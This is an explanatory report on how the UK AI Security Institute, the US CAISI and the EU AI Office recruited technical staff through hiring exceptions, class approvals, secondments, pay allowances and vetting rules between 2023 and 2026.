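# How governments staffed AI testing bodies: hiring exceptions, secondments and special pay in the UK, US and EU

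## How governments normally hire, and why AI testing bodies sought exceptions

AI testing bodies are government teams that examine the most capable AI models (frontier models) for dangerous abilities, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Their staff must be able to build and probe such models, and few people with those skills have ever worked for a government. Between 2023 and 2026 the UK, the US and the EU each tried to recruit them faster than ordinary public hiring allows. Between them, they appointed people without open advertisement, paid salary supplements, brought in a chair from outside government, took staff on loan, and used special US hiring authorities and EU fixed-term contracts.

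### The three bodies

The UK institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, then became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

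The US center (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards and measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. It started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) presented the government's plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. It changed its name again in autumn 2026, to CAISSI. NIST's general web page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

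The EU AI Office, created in 2024, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's 2024 AI Act, which lets the Commission demand documents from developers, fine them and evaluate their models.

The UK's DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants when the taskforce's chair arrived in June 2023. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join.

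### Why public hiring is slow by design

Before 1883, US federal jobs went largely to people with political or personal connections, under what was known as the spoils system. The Pendleton Act of that year created a competitive civil service, in which agencies compare applicants' qualifications after "fair and open competition". About 1.2 million federal employees held competitive posts in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025).

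The UK has had a Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments, for more than 170 years. Its head, Baroness Stuart, told MPs at a hearing that it is independent because a government cannot mark its own homework (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *The Work of the Civil Service Commission*, 2026). The EU institutions share a selection office, EPSO, which the European Parliament (2025) expects to meet the highest standards of "professionalism, impartiality and transparency".

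Open competition means the employer advertises the post publicly and must choose the best-ranked candidate (in US practice, usually someone from the top-ranked group). Most of the delay comes from making that ranking defensible. A US agency begins with a job analysis, which lists the tasks and the skills they require. It then posts an announcement containing 18 required items, including the starting pay and how the agency will rate applicants. After the deadline, its staff check whether each applicant is legally eligible, then whether each is qualified, and then rank those who remain, with a preference for military veterans. The hiring manager receives a list and starts interviewing only after these steps are finished.

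These steps protect applicants. The public notice lets people with no contacts in the agency find out about the job, and the ranking makes it harder for a manager to hire someone chosen before the job was advertised.

Equal treatment of candidates slows hiring in the EU. According to the *Annual Activity Report 2024* (2025) of the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), its management board decided in late 2023 that testing in all 24 official languages was the only legally sustainable course, so EPSO had to amend competitions it had already published with fewer languages. Candidates may also ask the selection board to review their results. The law sets no deadline for an answer, and replies have typically taken two to six months since 2024, according to EPSO's *Begäran om omprövning* (Swedish for "request for review").

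Fixed grades and published pay scales also guard against favouritism. Without them, a minister who could not give a friend a job could still triple the salary of a friend who already had one. The duties of a post therefore determine its grade, and the grade determines the pay. This leaves a manager little room to offer a particular person more, even when competing with another ministry. *Civil service workforce* (2023), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits UK public spending, compared pay for higher executive officers, a middle grade. The environment department's pay band stopped at £32,803, while the tax authority's began at £34,404 for work that the civil service regards as broadly equivalent.

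### How long it takes

Official figures on how long hiring takes exist for the UK and the US, but they cover different parts of the process. The National Audit Office surveyed the UK's 16 main departments. A year later, Cabinet Office minister Gould (2024) gave newer figures, measured differently, in *Civil Servants*, a written answer to Parliament. The US figure comes from *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026), published by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's central personnel agency. For the EU, the closest equivalent covers a single recruitment competition and appears in EPSO's *Indicative timeline for the reserve list of the scientific researchers competition*.

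| Hiring measured | Calendar time | Clock starts | Clock stops | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK departments, reported in 2023 | 100 days on average | Advert appears | Basic checks end, before any security vetting | National Audit Office |
| UK departments, April to June 2024, below the senior civil service | Departmental medians of 25 to 69 days | Advert closes | Candidate receives an offer | Gould |
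| US federal agencies, fiscal year 2024 | 101 days on average | Manager confirms the need to hire | First day at work | OPM |
| EU scientific researchers, competition of 2024 | At least nine months | Competition opens | Reserve list appears, before any job offer | EPSO |

The two British rows do not show that hiring sped up, because the newer "time to hire" figure covers only part of the process. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service workforce*, the government's reply to a parliamentary committee, defines the term to exclude the weeks when the advert is open and everything after the offer. Departments track a longer interval, "time to fill", which runs from internal approval to the recruit's arrival. It better measures how long a team waits for a new engineer, but Gould's answer did not include it.

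The British average of 100 days and the American average of 101 are close partly because they measure different periods. The American count, as defined in OPM's *Time to Hire Overview* (2023), starts before the job is advertised and ends when the new employee starts work. Measured that way, the British figure would be higher. I would not rely heavily on either average.

OPM acknowledges in its *FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) that it lacks complete and reliable government-wide hiring data, even as it aims to cut the average hiring time from 101 days to 80. That average also covers only completed hires. President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring in January 2025 and extended the freeze twice, to mid-October, with exceptions for areas such as national security and public safety.

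Security vetting can add months to hiring in the UK. Among the five departments that gave the National Audit Office comparable data, the middle level of clearance took 59 days on average and the highest took 171. The other eleven departments could not supply accurate figures.

Candidates who pass an EPSO competition join a reserve list from which EU institutions may later recruit. The competition for scientific researchers drew 7,496 applications, about 50% more than EPSO expected, and its reserve list was delayed from September 2025 to October or November. Generalist graduates waited longer. Euronews (2026) reported that EPSO had postponed their main competition several times while it changed test providers.

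The head of Britain's civil service announced plans in July 2026 to simplify recruitment and scrap its standard assessment framework (Markson, 2026, *Civil service recruitment*). The plans came too late for the taskforce, which on 7 September 2023 was appealing for researchers to help before the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November. If it had advertised a post that day and filled it at the average British pace, the recruit would have cleared basic checks in mid-December, about six weeks after the summit.

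According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), DSIT later argued to the regulator that the team had to work quickly towards an urgent goal and that government did not already employ people with the skills the team needed. Competitors for those people normally took a week from application to first day.

### Four permissions

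"Hiring flexibility" can mean any of several permissions, and an organisation may have one without the others. It may be allowed to appoint someone without the usual competition, to pay them more than the grade allows, to borrow them from another employer, or to keep them after they arrive.

A machine-learning engineer at a university laboratory might prefer to work for the UK institute but have a job offer from an AI company that wants an answer within a fortnight.

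If the institute has no permission to appoint her directly, it must advertise the job, and she must apply alongside everyone else. Hiring took an average of 84 days at even the fastest department in the auditors' survey, so she would be turning down a guaranteed job for the chance of this one.

Even if an AI testing institute could appoint a specialist immediately, it might lose her if it could offer only ordinary civil service pay. In March 2022, the median salary for UK government digital specialists at Grade 6, just below the senior civil service, ranged from £60,400 to £73,500 depending on the department. If a company offers several times that, she may well decide that she cannot afford to take the government job, even if she would prefer it.

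A university researcher may accept government pay but want to return to her laboratory after a year. To recruit her, the institute needs permission to borrow her through a secondment, in which she works for the institute while the university remains her employer, or a similar arrangement. Otherwise she would have to resign a post she may never get back, so she stays at the university. Yarin Gal kept his associate professorship at Oxford when the Frontier AI Taskforce recruited him as research director.

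Governments rushing to fill posts can easily overlook whether they will be allowed to keep the people they hire. Suppose a specialist is appointed for two years without competition and does well. To stay longer, she must enter an open competition for what is in effect her own job, and she may instead join the company she previously turned down. At Baroness Stuart's hearing, the MP Peter Lamb observed that the existing flexible routes into the civil service tend to be temporary. The European Parliament has complained of a similar problem in Brussels, and attributes the growing use of short-term contracts partly to EPSO's inefficiency.

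Different people grant these permissions, which is one reason a testing body can have some and lack others. In the UK, the Civil Service Commission rules on appointments without competition, while departments run their own pay systems within central cost limits. A staff loan needs the lending employer's consent. Since October 2025, a US agency has also needed a strategic hiring committee to approve each vacancy before filling it.

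### Capture and continuity cost

Capture happens when a public body's judgement shifts towards the interests of those it examines or those who supply its staff. It can happen without bribery. An engineer on loan from an AI company who expects to go back might hesitate over a harsh finding about its newest model, or might share its view of which dangers are worth testing for. Independence is much of the reason to have a testing body. The Frontier AI Taskforce argued in 2023 that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be assessing their own models. The taskforce also relied on those companies' promises of access to their models, so staffing is only one way a testing body can come to depend on the companies it tests.

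Continuity cost is the work, knowledge and relationships that a body loses when staff or leaders leave. If an engineer leaves after two years, there may be nobody else who can properly run the test code she leaves behind. Her successor won't know which odd result turned out to be a bug, or whom to call at a company when a model behaves strangely the night before its release. The body first has to find that successor, who can then learn most of this over time.

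## Hiring specialists without open competition in the UK

A British government department cannot legally hire someone from outside the civil service without open competition unless an exception covers the appointment. Section 10 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires selection "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition" and exempts only a few posts outright, such as ambassadors and ministers' special advisers.

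In 2017 an appeal judge held that prison teachers' contracts were void because the prison service had engaged them as sessional workers without an open competition. The teachers had brought employment claims. Barristers at Old Square Chambers thought the decision was of considerable significance for civil servants. An engineer who left an AI company for a job filled in breach of this rule would also risk having a void contract.

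### Ten exceptions and a salary threshold

Section 12 of the Act lets the Civil Service Commission make further exceptions if the needs of the civil service justify them, or if the civil service needs them to join a government employment initiative, such as a scheme for veterans or care leavers. AI specialists are hired on the first ground, which is broad enough to cover almost any staff shortage, so the practical limits are in the Commission's rulebook. *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018) contains ten numbered exceptions, and the Commission's *Exceptions* page still listed the same ten in August 2026.

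| Exception | Whom it covers | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Temporary appointments | People needed urgently, or for a short role | Two years |
| 2. Government employment programmes | People whose circumstances make it hard to compete for a job | Two years |
| 3. Secondments | People on loan from outside the civil service | Two years |
| 4. Highly specialist skills | People with skills the civil service lacks, where an open competition would probably not find anyone suitable in time | Two years |
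| 5. Former civil servants | People who left within the past five years and return at the same pay band or lower | None; the job may be permanent |
| 6. Northern Ireland civil servants | People originally appointed there through open competition | None stated |
| 7. Staff of other public bodies | Employees of bodies the Commission has accredited | None stated |
| 8 and 9. Transfers of organisations | Teams that move into the civil service with their work | None stated |
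| 10. Conversion to a permanent job | Junior staff who came in under 1 or 2 | Available after 12 months |

Only staff in the most junior grades can be made permanent, so this does not help an engineer whose two-year appointment is ending.

Departments can usually apply the two-year exceptions themselves. They need the Commission's permission in advance for a term of more than two years, for a second exception for the same person within 12 months, or for any exception at or above Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, which is the rank of director. The Pay Band 2 rule also applies to people of any grade whose full-time equivalent salary reaches the band's minimum. The minimum was £88,000 in March 2018. According to the *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026), it rose from £100,000 to £105,000 on 1 April 2026.

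The salary rule brings ordinary engineers into a process meant for directors, because the UK institute pays its technical staff an allowance on top of civil service pay. In spring 2026, AISI publicly advertised a research engineer post at £85,000 to £135,000. If it had filled such posts by exception under the new threshold, its parent department, DSIT, could have approved an engineer on £100,000 by itself, but would have needed the regulator's permission to hire one on £110,000 for the same work.

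### Hiring before class approvals

The taskforce recruited its first specialists in 2023 under these ordinary rules. The Commission began piloting class approvals with the institute only in 2024, so the pilot cannot explain how quickly the team hired in its first year.

That year, DSIT could already appoint a specialist paid below the salary threshold for up to two years on its own authority, or take one on loan from a university. It could also ask the Commission to approve better-paid specialists individually. These older permissions are the more likely explanation for the early hiring, helped by the deadline of a prime minister's summit. It is hard to establish which permission was used for each recruit, because the Commission published details of senior exceptions only once a year until October 2024.

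A team competing with AI companies can lose candidates if it has to ask for approval one person at a time. The department has to choose someone, write a business case for that person and wait for an answer, and the candidate may accept another offer in the meantime. In *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, explained that the regulator looks for reasons why existing staff could not do the job or why an open competition could not fill it. The Commission may approve the request, approve it with conditions such as a shorter term, or reject it.

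### How class approvals work

For a class approval, a department describes a kind of appointment, and the Civil Service Commission sets conditions and the number of appointments in advance. The department can then hire people who fit those terms without asking permission each time. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* distinguishes this from a bulk approval, which covers a group of people whom the department has already named. The 2010 Act provides a basis for class approvals by letting the Commission frame its rules around "descriptions of appointments" and regulate how departments select people under an exception.

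The UK institute began by making a business case. It had to argue that its work was urgent and that government lacked the necessary skills, and to show how it would assess people without a formal competition. It introduced several rounds of technical and behavioural interviews, and the Civil Service Commission made both kinds a condition of approval. The Commission also restricted the types of role the institute could fill this way and at first allowed only a small number of appointments.

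The institute's hiring process is still demanding. In November 2026 its careers page, AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed one or two skills assessments for technical jobs, such as a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. With three to six rounds after the CV, the institute seems unlikely to match its competitors' one-week hiring, though the Commission's account of the pilot gives no hiring times. The main time saving may come from dropped requirements, such as waiting for a closing date before comparing candidates.

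After each hire, the institute had to report the details to the Commission, which checked them against the conditions. After a period of regular reports and meetings, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. It called this "earned autonomy". The Commission has since given class approvals to other organisations.

The last step is publication, which the Civil Service Commission's *Operational information transparency policy* (2025) schedules twice a year for senior appointments made through class approvals and monthly for those the Commission approves individually. Outsiders may therefore wait several months longer to learn of a class-approved appointment, even though the Commission examined that person less closely beforehand.

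Most public information about the pilot comes from the Commission, which designed it and regards it as a success. In its account, the Commission explains the rules clearly but does not compare the pilot with ordinary hiring or report how many candidates failed the interviews or turned down an offer. It is therefore hard to judge whether the rules produced better or faster hires.

### The appointments on record

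The published list for April to September 2025 contains 33 people, of whom 15 went to the UK institute. Six of those 15 entries are dated late October, after the period ended. The dates show when DSIT notified the Commission, so some people may have started work earlier or later.

| Notified in 2025 | Number | Jobs at the UK institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 3 | Head of testing; head of alignment; research engineer |
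| May | 1 | Technical engagement lead |
| July | 4 | Data scientist for societal resilience; software engineer; research lead; software engineering lead |
| September | 1 | Software engineering manager |
| October | 6 | Lead research engineer for societal impacts; research engineer; chief information security officer; technical programme manager; software engineer; senior research scientist |

DSIT's entry for a research engineer, reported on 10 April 2025, gives a name, a job title, a term of 24 months and "PB2", for Pay Band 2. The list uses that label for anyone paid at that level, so it does not mean that the engineer, or either of the two software engineers in the table, held a director's job.

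All 15 were temporary appointments with 24-month terms. The other 18 people on the list, who included lawyers at the competition regulator and academics advising the Foreign Office, were all secondees. The institute was the only body on the list that used class approvals to hire its own staff rather than to take people on secondment.

Surprisingly, the institute did not use the exception for highly specialist skills, which seems to suit its needs. Few departments use it. In 2024–25 it accounted for only five of the 461 requests that the Commission considered, compared with 180 for temporary appointments. This may be because a department using it must predict that an open competition would fail, whereas a temporary appointment requires only that the need is urgent or the job is short.

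The justification for the exception weakened over time. In 2023, with a summit eight weeks away, the need was clearly urgent. By April 2025 the institute was almost two years old, counting from the start of the taskforce, and a head of testing is hardly a short-term need for an organisation that exists to do testing. The better argument for an exception by then was that specialists would not wait for an ordinary competition. Owen makes a similar argument, naming AI as a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit".

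### How many exceptions, and how many staff

The 15 appointments are a minimum. The list leaves out people whose names the Commission withheld for confidentiality, and everyone paid below the threshold.

Some of the lower-paid recruits appear in replies to freedom-of-information requests. DSIT's *Response* (2024) of 30 August counted 13 appointments by exception in July 2024 and three in August. The department said this number was typical and that many recent appointments were of technical staff for the institute. A fuller reply two weeks later, also titled *Response* (2024), listed the appointments between 4 July and 19 August by grade. Five of the 15 were technical staff at the institute, one at Grade 7 and four at senior executive officer, a grade lower.

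Together these records list 20 appointments. They cover only about eight months of the institute's existence, so the true total must be much higher.

In its annual report for 2024–25, the Civil Service Commission (2025) rated DSIT's recruitment "fair", the second-best of four ratings, along with 19 of the other 38 organisations that it audited in full. Each full audit examined six recruitment campaigns and six exceptions from across the organisation, so DSIT's rating may reflect very few of the institute's appointments, or none. Across government, the Commission recorded 99 serious breaches of its rules that year, and a common one was appointing someone by exception above the salary threshold without first seeking approval. A department hiring many well-paid engineers could easily make that mistake, and a class approval reduces the chance of it.

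DSIT had one frontier AI researcher in June 2023. By August 2025 the institute reportedly had about 250 staff, 90 of them technical, which implies a net gain of three or four technical people a month. The two figures are not quite comparable, because technical staff include software engineers and security specialists as well as researchers.

In May 2026 another report gave the institute "roughly 100 employees". This probably meant technical staff, who would then have grown slightly from 90. If it meant everyone, the institute had lost about 150 people, more than half its staff, in nine months, which would probably have been noticed. The institute was also still hiring. DSIT reported six new senior appointments on a single day in October 2025, and the institute was advertising for a research engineer the following spring. An organisation can hire while it shrinks, so this evidence is not conclusive,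 but a reasonable estimate for 2026 is about 100 technical staff and a larger total.

The published list shows 15 well-paid recruits between April and October 2025, or about two a month, and excludes anyone below the pay threshold. The institute's net gain was three or four people a month, which suggests that exceptions supplied a large share of technical hiring. The comparison is rough because the institute also had to replace people who left, and some of the 15 may have been extending earlier contracts.

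### Nationality and security vetting

An exception removes the requirement for open competition, but the other conditions of government employment still apply. Nationality could have been the hardest of these to meet in a field as international as AI, but the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and will sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain in the UK or settled status under the EU scheme.

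Vetting is less flexible. Not every job requires it, but the two lower levels, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent UK residence. The highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten years.

These residence periods fit badly with two-year appointments. A researcher who moves from California to London for a 24-month term will usually reach the two years of residence needed for Security Clearance in the month her contract ends. Until then, she can do only work that needs no clearance, which may exclude her from some testing related to national security. She would have to stay another eight years to qualify for Developed Vetting. The institute's freedom to recruit abroad is therefore most useful for research that does not require classified material.

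Even people who have lived in Britain all their lives can wait months for clearance, and a class approval does nothing to shorten that.

### Do exceptions favour insiders?

An employer that doesn't advertise a post can only appoint people it already knows of. If two engineers would do a job equally well but only one used to work with a team leader at the institute, that engineer would be approached and the other would never hear about the job. Frontier AI research is a small field in which many people have shared a laboratory or a supervisor, so the institute could unintentionally hire from a few circles of friends.

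Open competition is designed to prevent hiring through personal connections, and its rules also require selection panel members to declare whether they already know an applicant. An exception removes the duties to advertise the job and rank applicants. With a class approval, the Commission also agrees to a category of appointments before it knows who will be appointed, so it can ask how the institute found a particular engineer only after she has the job.

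The interviews are the strongest remaining safeguard. A well-connected candidate who cannot write code should fail a coding test, and several interviewers are harder to sway than one. But passing the tests shows only that a candidate is good enough. The law normally requires hiring the best available person, and who that is depends on who else might have applied.

Public advertising would largely answer that question, and the institute does advertise. The research engineer post in spring 2026 was open to people with no ties to the institute, and its careers page invites applications from people of many backgrounds. But the Commission's lists do not record whether each of the 15 recruits answered an advert or was called by a former colleague.

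Publishing the names of well-paid appointees lets journalists and rival candidates look for connections. This check is missing for lower-paid staff. DSIT withheld every name but one from its list of appointments in the summer of 2024, because data protection law covers staff below the senior civil service. People who had no chance to compete for a job also cannot complain to the Commission, because it accepts complaints only about competitions.

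The best evidence on how departments use exceptions is the regulator's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024), carried out after several appointments that summer attracted public attention. The Commission examined 550 appointments that departments had approved for themselves in July and August, about half the number it would have expected from the previous year's figures. It was "largely satisfied", and found that some departments made appointees declare conflicts of interest to their director and agree on how to handle them. In other cases, the paperwork did not explain why the department had chosen that person or why it needed the full two years before holding a competition.

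The review did not cover class approvals and made no finding about the institute. Its point about two-year terms still seems relevant, because all 15 of the institute's listed recruits received two-year terms, the longest a department can normally give. The reason may be that a shorter term would be a much worse offer for a specialist deciding whether to leave a secure job. But that does not explain why an open competition would have been impossible for two years.

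The Commission asked departments to record how they identified each person and to examine conflicts of interest properly. In *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026), it found that 52% of the 70 organisations it regulates had fully adopted all its recommendations, and the other organisations had partly adopted them. The recommendation on the approval form, which is supposed to include questions about conflicts, had the lowest uptake, at about two-thirds of organisations.

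The Commission refused eight of the 461 requests it received in 2024–25. Of the 126 requests for new appointments at or above the Pay Band 2 threshold, it refused none and approved 12 only in part. Refusals may be rare because departments often consult the Commission before they apply, which could keep weak cases from reaching it, or because the Commission finds it hard to refuse a minister's priority. *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025) reported 442 cases between January and November 2025, 176 of them at or above Pay Band 2. The department that wants to hire the person remains responsible for background checks.

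On this evidence, the safeguards work fairly well against the hiring of unqualified friends but much less well against favouritism towards qualified ones. The evidence does not show that the institute has favoured insiders. The Commission could make the objection testable by adding a column to its published list showing how the institute first came into contact with each recruit.

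## Paying above the civil service grade

The UK institute can appoint an engineer by exception, but doing so does not raise her pay. To offer her more than an ordinary civil servant earns, the institute adds a technical talent allowance to a civil service base salary. AISI tells applicants that the allowance is part of their pay and that they can spend it on anything.

### The pay table

Most offers to technical staff fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The figures below come from *Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute job advert for researchers who try to break the safeguards on AI models. The advert closed on 30 September 2026.

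| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up roughly 40% to 50% of pay at every level. Levels 6 and 7 share a base salary, so a specialist who moves from the top of Level 6 to Level 7 receives the whole £10,000 rise as allowance.

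The pay range for Levels 3 to 6 has not risen since at least 2024, when the AI Safety Institute (2024) offered senior software engineers £65,000 to £135,000. The Level 6 base has since risen by £5,835 from £68,770, and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. Civil service pay rises have therefore increased the base but not the advertised total, while inflation has reduced the total's real value. An individual can still earn more by moving up a level.

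### What the allowance does to a pension

The AI Security Institute contributes 28.97% of a specialist's base salary to their pension and nothing on the allowance. *Research Scientist, AISI*, an advert still online in April 2026, lists an older pay scale on which Level 6 pays £135,000, made up of a £68,770 base and a £66,230 allowance. The employer's pension contribution is about £19,900 a year on that base, compared with about £39,100 if the full £135,000 were pensionable. Splitting the salary saves the employer about £19,200 a year, or £38,400 over a two-year appointment.

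The main civil service scheme promises a pension based on pensionable pay and length of service, whatever the employer contributes, so the specialist does not lose £19,200 a year in savings. Each year she builds up about 51% of the pension she would earn if all £135,000 were pensionable. She presumably pays no contributions of her own on the allowance either, so she takes home more now. Someone in her twenties who plans to stay for two years may think that a fair trade, but it is a worse one for a professor in her fifties with a good university pension.

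With the newer base of £74,605, the contribution rises to about £21,600 and the employer's saving falls to about £17,500. The base increase therefore benefited Level 6 staff, even though their advertised total stayed the same.

Applicants could easily misread the offer. The *Research Scientist* advert listed an employer pension contribution of £24,624, which is 28.97% of the full £85,000 salary. On the Level 4 base salary in the same advert, the contribution would be about £12,300. The larger figure probably came from standard departmental wording that ignored the allowance, since the institute specifies "base salary" on its careers page and in its newer adverts.

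### Who approves the pay

The government already has a framework for paying more to digital staff who are hard to recruit, long known as the DDaT (digital, data and technology) pay framework. Departments that adopt it can pay skills-based allowances for jobs on an agreed list. The institute keeps its technical jobs outside the framework because, it says, they require deep expertise in frontier AI safety and advanced AI architectures.

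It has not stated in its adverts who approved its allowance, but the general rules narrow the possibilities. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) allows a department to set pay for grades below the senior civil service with its own secretary of state's approval, if the year's changes add no more than 3.5% to its pay costs. New allowances count towards that limit. To exceed it, the department needs to submit a business case, normally to the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister who controls public spending.

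If similar rules applied in 2023, either DSIT's secretary of state fitted the allowance within the annual limit or the Treasury agreed to an exception. Both are plausible. Thirty allowances of £50,000 would have cost £1.5 million a year, or £1,000 for each of the roughly 1,500 civil servants DSIT then had. That would have been hard to fit into a normal pay round, though perhaps not impossible.

HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) separately requires the Chief Secretary's approval for new appointments with total pay above £174,000 or a bonus above £25,000. Allowances count towards the £174,000, but a normal pension does not. The Treasury describes the threshold as a trigger for scrutiny rather than a cap, and tells departments to allow at least three weeks for a decision. Once the Chief Secretary has approved the pay for a post, the department can offer the next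 holder up to 5% more without seeking approval again. *Departments get greater freedom to raise senior salaries without ministerial approval*, in Civil Service World, described this freedom as slight.

Before July 2025, the threshold at which new salaries needed the Chief Secretary's approval was £150,000 (Markson, 2025, *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*). The institute's top specialist salary of £145,000 is just below that, which may be why the scale stops there. The threshold then rose by £24,000, but over a year later the institute's highest level was still £145,000.

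The AI Safety Institute makes exceptions to its usual pay range for leaders. In its 2025 advert *Research Director*, it gave £105,000 to £145,000 as the usual range for senior technical staff and offered to consider more for the director post. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's advert *Director AISI* listed a range of £100,000 to £162,500.

Every salary at Levels 5 to 7 also reaches the £105,000 at which an exception needs the Civil Service Commission's approval.

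### Pay bands at the US center

Under its Alternative Personnel Management System, NIST groups the narrow grades of the General Schedule (GS), the main federal pay scale, into broad bands. It pays no separate allowance. Managers can place recruits within a band according to the recruits' experience, and later pay rises depend on performance. A strong engineer can therefore get a substantial rise without a promotion.

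In a 2026 notice under direct-hire authority, CAISI sought technical staff in bands ZP-IV and ZP-V (ZP is NIST's code for scientific and engineering professionals). Applicants needed a year's experience at the level of GS-12 for ZP-IV, or GS-14 for ZP-V. GS-14 is a fairly senior grade in an ordinary agency.

On the 2025 federal pay tables, the equivalent ordinary grades in the Washington area ran from about $120,600 to a legal cap of $195,200, which also limits NIST's bands. The cap is almost equal to the UK institute's Level 7 pay of £145,000, which The New York Times converted to about $195,000 in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

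A British minister can approve a salary above £174,000 if the department makes a good enough case, but a NIST manager who has offered the top of the pay band can only add something other than salary. Federal agencies may pay recruitment incentives, normally up to 25% of basic pay for each year the recruit agrees to serve, but CAISI's notice did not mention one.

### How far short of company pay

Neither body pays close to what leading AI companies do. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that many of the UK institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages. A researcher who left a package of $2 million a year for a Level 7 salary would take a pay cut of about 90%. Such comparisons are rough because company packages often include shares whose value can change, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

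The pay gap between government and AI companies predates the institute. When the institute published its first job adverts in November 2023, The Stack cited a 2018 report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million.

The UK institute still pays well compared with other public employers. In August 2026 The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered research associates £45,505 to £51,465 and senior research associates up to £58,482, all below the UK institute's lowest technical salary of £65,000. Even The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* post, advertised that October, paid £96,000 to £115,000, no more than the top of the UK institute's Level 5.

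Joining the institute could therefore mean a 90% pay cut for one recruit and a one-third raise for another who came from a university. The allowance probably did most to widen the choice of candidates among academics and engineers at smaller firms, who would have to take a pay cut for an ordinary civil service salary but not for the institute's.

### Did higher pay cause the fast hiring?

The institute advertised salaries of £85,000 to £135,000 from its launch, when the average London civil servant earned about £39,000. It then built a large technical team within two years, which is consistent with higher pay having helped it recruit. Without the allowance, its most senior engineers would have earned less than £70,000.

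But in its second progress report, in autumn 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," it wrote, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. The progress report also announced that Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI.

Leung, by then the institute's chief technology adviser, later told the Civil Service Commission that its new hiring process had "enabled us to compete successfully" for people in demand worldwide. I give this limited weight as evidence against the importance of pay, because the Commission was publicising its own scheme and probably didn't ask her about salaries.

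The American center is a more useful comparison because it has nearly the same salary ceiling as the UK institute but a smaller staff. Budgets explain some of the difference. The New York Times put the American center's funding for 2026 at about $10 million, which would pay for roughly 50 people at the top salary if it spent nothing on computing, offices or pensions. The UK institute has had £360 million in government backing. American recruits may also have better offers nearby, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pay, but it shows that a salary near $195,000 is not enough to build a large team.

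The British institute's technical staff also began to grow more slowly, though its pay scale had not changed. It was gaining three or four technical staff a month up to August 2025, when it had about 90. By June 2026 it had "over 100", a net gain of perhaps one or two a month. Its total staff seems to have fallen over the same period, from around 250 to about 200. Flat pay may have become less attractive as companies raised their offers, or the institute may have reached the size it wanted. In either case, the pay allowance alone cannot explain the earlier rate of growth.

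The large pay cuts suggest that, for at least some specialists, government pay has to be tolerable rather than competitive. Suppose an engineer needs £90,000 a year to cover rent and childcare in London. She cannot take the job at the Level 5 base salary of £61,620, however much she believes in the work. At £105,000 she can, and her decision then depends on the work itself, access to unreleased models and whether the offer arrives before a rival's, so another £20,000 would not change her mind.

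Many recruits also see the job as temporary. Some described it to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty", and the institute's 2024 advert for software engineers offered terms of 18 to 24 months. People may accept a pay cut for two years that they would refuse for a whole career, particularly if they have savings from a previous company.

A serious weakness of this argument is that it relies on people who accepted jobs at the institute. Those who needed £200,000 are not there to be interviewed, and there may be many of them. The lowest pay people will tolerate also varies, so each increase would probably bring in a few more candidates. The evidence supports the claim that a government can recruit some excellent people at a small fraction of company pay. It does not show that the institute has all the people it needs, and The New York Times described recruiting as a challenge for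 it.

My best guess is that much of the hiring needed the allowance, but that the allowance alone would have persuaded very few people to join. Figures on how many candidates turned down offers, and how many of those cited salary, would be a much better test.

### Colleagues on ordinary pay

The specialists work alongside civil servants who receive no allowance. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* post paid £81,000 to £117,800, so even at the top of the range, its holder would earn less than the lowest-paid Level 6 engineer. A deputy director who started at £100,000 would earn £45,000 less than a Level 7 researcher.

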